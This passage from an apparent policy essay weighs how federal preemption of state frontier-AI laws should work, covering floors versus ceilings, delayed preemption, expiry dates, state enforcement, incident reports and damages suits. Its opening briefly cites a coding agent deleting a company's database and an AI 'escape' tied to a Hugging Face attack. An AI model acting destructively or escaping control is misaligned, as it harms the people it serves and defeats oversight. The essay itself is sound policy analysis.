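The two sentences together would still put some measures on the wrong side of the boundary, most commonly requirements to report small incidents. If federal law required developers to report every loss of control, Ohio could not require a report when a coding agent deleted a furniture company's database, even though the damage was local. Congress could restore a casualty threshold for incident reports alone, since reports come after the event. But the federal side would then exclude an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face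 attack, which injured nobody but concerned the whole country.

Audits that cover several risks would also be awkward. A developer may use the same staff and software to watch for requests about nerve gas and for conversations about suicide. The state could order an audit of the suicide work but not of the nerve gas work, so two auditors might inspect the same system and reach different conclusions.

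Risks missing from the list create the opposite error. If California regulated how laboratories use AI to build more capable AI before Congress added that subject to the list, its rule would govern several of the country's leading developers and so affect people in the other 49 states, who cannot vote in California.

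## What should states still be able to do inside the federal domain?

States could keep some power over a subject even if it becomes a federal responsibility. Congress could let them set stricter rules, enforce the federal rules, receive incident reports, hear victims' lawsuits, or do any combination of these.

These powers matter most when a federal agency does not do its job. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarizes it, one Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the bodies that assess the richest developers. If a secretary who thought the risks were exaggerated left the post empty for three years, nobody would write rules, license assessors or read reports, and the states would not be allowed to step in. Congress should plan for that possibility as carefully as for a diligent agency.

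### The case for one rulebook

Rep. Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A ceiling would prevent such a patchwork on the subjects it covered.

The most persuasive argument for a ceiling is that stricter state rules add up. Suppose federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours and an audit every year. Oregon shortens the deadline to 24 hours, Ohio adds a second annual audit, and Maine requires a monthly risk assessment. A developer with one national model has to satisfy all three, although no legislature voted for that combination or considered its total cost.

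On the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most, and that some services may leave states where compliance is too difficult. This argument applies better to chatbot laws than to frontier laws, which put most of their duties on large companies.

CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, has also put a price on state AI laws. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He adds two sums:

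- Cheaper contracts save $39 billion. The government spends about $1.3 trillion on professional services in a decade, and AI already makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. If uniform rules increased AI use among contractors by 20%, productivity would rise by 3%, and competition would force contractors to pass on the savings.
- Higher tax receipts bring in $561 billion. Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Federal receipts average 17.3% of GDP, so Wagener applies that share to each year's gain.

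The tax figure makes up almost all of the total, but it is seriously flawed. Wagener compares an economy with all of the projected gain from AI to one with none of it, and credits the whole difference to preemption. Yet he argues only that adoption would probably slow significantly without preemption, so some of the gain would arrive anyway. If state laws would have reduced the gain by a tenth, preemption would be worth about $56 billion in tax. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had used a different growth forecast and put the total at up to $269 billion.

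The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind. Wagener counts 131 enacted by states in 2025, using data last updated that July, before any state had a frontier law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's figures have a similar problem. Crenshaw explains that the Chamber projected a possible loss of 92,000 jobs by applying the effects of Colorado's 2024 act to the whole country. That act concerned discrimination, and Colorado has since replaced it. Neither estimate helps Congress decide whether a state may demand faster reports of stolen model weights.

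### When Congress does not act

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during two decades when Congress stalled. Events of the past year support his view. Three states enacted frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills, and eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July. But Saxena reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

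Barring state rules without setting federal ones could make Congress even slower to act. Bullock argues that once Congress has barred the states from regulating, it has less reason to pass federal rules in exchange for preemption. Legislators would also lose evidence they need, because nobody would learn from experience which state rules help and which are a nuisance. Colorado's act, for example, persuaded many people of the case for preemption before it took effect. Bullock adds that a long ban could hurt the industry, since the public may demand much harsher regulation if AI causes serious harm while states are barred from acting.

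He also accepts one argument for acting early, which is that rules a state writes too soon can become entrenched and steer a young technology in the wrong direction. Congress could override such rules, but if it is too slow to write its own safety law, it may also be too slow to remove a bad state one.

On balance, the floor is safer while the federal agency is new. The worry that state rules will pile up is mostly hypothetical so far, since the three frontier laws share nearly all of their core duties. The past year's record, however, gives reason to doubt federal capacity. A floor still needs a quick way to deal with state rules that do more harm than good.

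### Who decides what is "more protective"?

Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and displace the rest. A federal law might require incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit of everything in a developer's safety framework. A hypothetical Michigan law might require reports within 24 hours but an audit of only the security of model weights.

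A judge who compares the two laws as wholes has no formula for deciding whether two days' extra warning matters more than a thorough audit. If Michigan loses, its residents lose the faster reports because of a weakness in an unrelated section of the law.

Comparing the laws duty by duty avoids this problem. Michigan keeps its 24-hour deadline, and the federal audit applies in full. The developer must pass the federal audit whether or not Michigan's also applies, so removing the state audit mainly saves the developer paperwork.

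Someone still has to make the comparison, and each candidate has a drawback.

| Who decides | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Quick, and needs no federal staff | Would nearly always approve its own law |
| Commerce Department | Has technical staff | Could reject every state law, or never reply |
| Federal courts | Independent of both governments | May take years, and may disagree with one another |
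| Congress, in the statute | Settles the method in advance | Cannot foresee every state rule |

Congress could reduce disputes by letting a state duty stand only if a company that obeys it would also satisfy the matching federal duty. Michigan's reporting rule would pass this test because a company that reports within 24 hours also meets a 72-hour federal deadline. Michigan's audit rule would fail because an audit of model weights alone would not satisfy a federal duty to audit everything.

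The test is harder to apply to a rule that is stricter in one way and weaker in another. If Michigan required reports within 24 hours only when somebody was hurt, its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but its rule would not cover most thefts of model weights. Judges should compare the rules incident by incident, applying Michigan's deadline to injuries and the federal deadline to everything else.

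A rule can also pass the test and still be dangerous. For example, a state might order companies to publish every software flaw within 24 hours, before anyone has a patch. The Commerce Department therefore needs the power to object to a state duty on stated security grounds. The law would remain in force until a court upheld the objection, though in an emergency the court could suspend the duty within hours. If the department's office has no staff, no one will file an objection and the state law will remain in force.

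Under a waiver system, by contrast, a state must wait for federal permission before it acts, and an AI agency with nobody in charge would grant no waivers. Hung includes waivers among the tools for a more balanced federal-state system, and California's vehicle rules show that waivers are valuable but fragile. The Trump administration withdrew part of California's permission in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress voted to cancel several waivers in 2025.

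### Waiting for federal rules

Congress also has to decide when states lose their power to regulate. In Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a coalition asks Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it develops a durable national framework, arguing that fragmentation already threatens national security.

Bullock would have Congress decide how to regulate before it displaces state law. A statute could go further and displace each state duty only on the day developers must comply with the federal version. California's incident reporting rule would then stay in force until the federal reporting system opened, and its safety framework rule until the federal framework duty began.

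This protects the public well if the agency never starts work. It also gives companies that want uniform rules a reason to press for them, instead of enjoying a period with none. Congress did something similar with hazardous waste in 1984. It set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards, and if the agency missed them, a ban on putting certain wastes in the ground would take effect automatically. This gave waste companies their own reason to want the standards on time.

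The industry objects that an unfriendly or understaffed agency could leave fifty sets of state rules in force by doing nothing. That is a real drawback, but Congress can shorten the wait by writing the main federal duties into the statute. A harder problem is that an agency could issue token rules just to trigger the bar on state rules. A later secretary could also dismantle a working federal programme after the states had given up their own.

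States should regain their power if the federal duty ends or stops operating. The trigger must be a fact anyone can check, such as the agency having no system for receiving reports or no licensed assessor for 180 days. A vaguer trigger, such as "inadequate enforcement", would invite years of argument. The FRONTIER Act already asks the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, for a yearly report on the market for independent assessors, and a broader report could supply the facts. But Congress should not let the Comptroller General decide when state power returns, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

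### One duty for another

States give up less if Congress overrides only the state duties it replaces with federal ones. Under this approach, a federal incident reporting requirement would override only state laws on incident reporting. Bullock gives the example of a federal bill on transparency and whistleblowers, which could override the matching sections of SB 53 and leave other state law in place.

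The June draft's federal duties came close to this, though its preemption clause did not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's requirements on transparency, critical incidents, whistleblowers and independent verification, all subjects that one or more of the three state laws also cover.

Two laws can both have whistleblower sections but offer very different protection. Suppose an engineer warns officials that a model could help someone make a pathogen, although her employer has broken no law. California law protects her if the danger is specific and substantial. Bullock found that the June draft would have protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. If Congress had replaced California's whistleblower section with the draft's, the company could have fired her for the warning.

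He found a similar weakness in the draft's audit provisions. Commerce could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records, but the developer might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. A one-for-one clause should therefore require the federal duty to carry a penalty and to cover at least the same people and events as the state duty it displaces.

Even a federal rule identical to the state rule it replaces does little good if the federal agency is inactive, because the state's attorney general could have enforced the old rule and nobody enforces the new one. One-for-one replacement therefore has to come with another safeguard, such as delayed preemption or state enforcement.

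### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad bargain and forces Congress to reconsider it. Fiefia thinks even three years is too long, and Bullock suggests two. If a three-year bar had begun when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, states could not respond to what that model and its successors can do until April 2029.

Companies can reply that they need stable rules to plan audits and hire staff, and that two years is barely long enough for an agency to write rules and see whether they work. Bullock's shorter term is easier to defend when the bar on state laws comes without working federal rules.

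Temporary bans on state action also tend to last. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, which it renewed repeatedly and made permanent in 2016. States that expected to regain this power in 2001 never did, though supporters of the ban could say that each renewal gave Congress a chance to reconsider.

An expiry date helps only if states are ready for it. The Texas legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so if a bar on state laws ended in September 2029, Texas might have no new law before 2031 unless the governor called a special session. A state could avoid the gap by passing a law in advance that took effect on the expiry date, but the FRONTIER Act's clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" certain laws. Congress could let states prepare by removing the word "adopt".

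The federal duties should outlast the bar on state laws. Under the June draft, both would have expired on the same day, leaving people in the 47 states without frontier laws with no direct protection from either government until their legislatures acted.

During the three years that the office is empty, an expiry date offers no protection until the last day, so it works best as a backstop to other safeguards.

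### State attorneys general as enforcers

Letting states enforce the federal rules adds enforcers but no new rules. States that opted in under the FRONTIER Act could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of either the transparency duties or the assessment duties of the richest developers.

Consumer finance shows why state enforcement of federal law matters. A 2010 statute lets state attorneys general enforce much of the law that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers. In February 2025 the bureau dropped its case against Capital One over the interest it paid on savings accounts. New York's attorney general sued the bank that May.

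However, states can enforce only duties that have taken effect. With the Under Secretary's post empty, a state could still sue a developer that published no safety framework, because the act itself requires one. But it could not sue over a vague framework if no one had written the minimum standards, or enforce the assessment duty before Commerce had licensed an assessor. Congress could fix this by including default rules in the statute that apply until the agency replaces them.

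If the U.S. attorney general could halt a state case by bringing a federal one, two governments could not punish a company for the same failure, but a weak federal case could also shield the company. The Clean Water Act's rule for private suits against polluters is a better model. Anyone who plans to sue must give 60 days' notice, and a government case blocks the suit only if officials are pursuing it diligently. Under the same rule for AI, a state could take over if the federal case stalled.

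### Access to incident reports

A state needs incident reports to warn its hospitals and utilities and to decide whether a company has broken the law. Federal officials could forward copies, but states would not receive them if the federal agency was inactive. It would be better for developers to file the same report with both governments at once. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the June draft would have required this within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

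Direct filing also solves much of the problem with classified reports. An incident report usually starts as a private company's account of its own systems. Classified information tends to enter later, when federal officials add what they know, such as which foreign intelligence service stole the model weights and how American intelligence found out. The state could receive the company's account without those additions.

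A governor sometimes needs the additions. If the FBI learns that the thieves plan to attack water systems in Arizona, the state has to know. Under an order President Obama signed in 2010, governors may already see classified information without a background investigation, and other state officials can obtain clearances. An AI statute could require federal officials to brief a cleared state official when a classified incident threatens that state, and to write an unclassified warning for the people who run the water systems. If federal officials failed to do so, the state would still have the company's original report.

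The main objection to sending states AI incident reports is that fifty offices would hold details of flaws that attackers could use, and some states have less secure networks than others. Developers should therefore be able to leave out working attack code and exact technical details until a patch is ready. Public records requests could also expose what the reports contain. A 2015 federal law on cyber threats exempts information that companies share under it from state disclosure laws, and Congress could extend that protection to AI incident reports.

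### Damages suits

A jury can find a company negligent and award damages even if no agency has written a rule. If the federal office were empty, lawsuits would be one of the few remaining ways to make a careless developer pay. But a lawsuit works only after somebody has been hurt and can prove why. If model weights are stolen but nobody has yet misused them, the public may have nothing to sue over.

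Most preemption proposals include a savings clause that would preserve "generally applicable" state law, including negligence and product liability. Just Security warns that this clause may protect less than it seems. In lawsuits over suicides and violence involving chatbots, developers have argued that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service. They have also argued that they owe users no duty of care under negligence law. If a court agreed that a chatbot is a service, a state could amend its law to count AI models as products. But the amended law would single out AI, so the savings clause might no longer protect it.

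The FRONTIER Act's list of three subjects should leave room for such an amendment, but a broader ceiling might not. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly preserving state-law claims for death, injury and property loss, along with state laws that explain how existing claims apply to AI.

Developers have a fair complaint if a jury can punish them for doing what a federal safety rule required. The statute could give them a defence for harm caused by following a specific federal requirement. Companies could not use the defence if the agency had written no such requirement, which would also give the industry a reason to want an active agency.

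### Would fifty regimes return?

Critics of these powers can reply that states can effectively set rules through enforcement and lawsuits, without passing legislation. If Ohio's attorney general wins a settlement over one developer's vague safety framework, every other developer will rewrite its own framework to match the settlement. A large jury verdict can have the same effect. Wagener warns that the risk of a lawsuit by a "hostile state attorney general" can freeze a whole category of AI tools in one state, and that the effect can spread across the country if insurers refuse coverage.

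Most attorneys general are also elected politicians, and their priorities can change suddenly. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. A developer might reasonably doubt that fifty such officials would interpret the same sentence of federal law the same way.

Congress can address much of this by limiting how states use their powers. It could send all enforcement suits to federal court, make the agency's published interpretation binding on every enforcer, and allow only one penalty per violation, shared among the states. Developers could use one form for every incident report. Many enforcers would then apply the same set of rules, and an attorney general who disliked the federal standard could not replace it with a stricter one.

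Damages suits would remain less uniform, because negligence law differs between states. Makers of cars, ladders and software already deal with those differences, and Congress has seldom abolished the claims for that reason.

The critics' strongest point is that a federal floor allows fifty different rules. Vehicle emissions law offers a possible compromise. Other states may adopt California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards, the federal one and California's. For AI, Congress could allow one stricter state standard on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which any other state could adopt. Developers would know the most that any state could require of them, and the public could rely on the state standard if the federal office had no staff. The drawback is that one state would have far more influence than the others. If that state were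 California, people in Ohio would again depend on a legislature they cannot vote for, although their own legislature could at least decide whether to adopt its rules.
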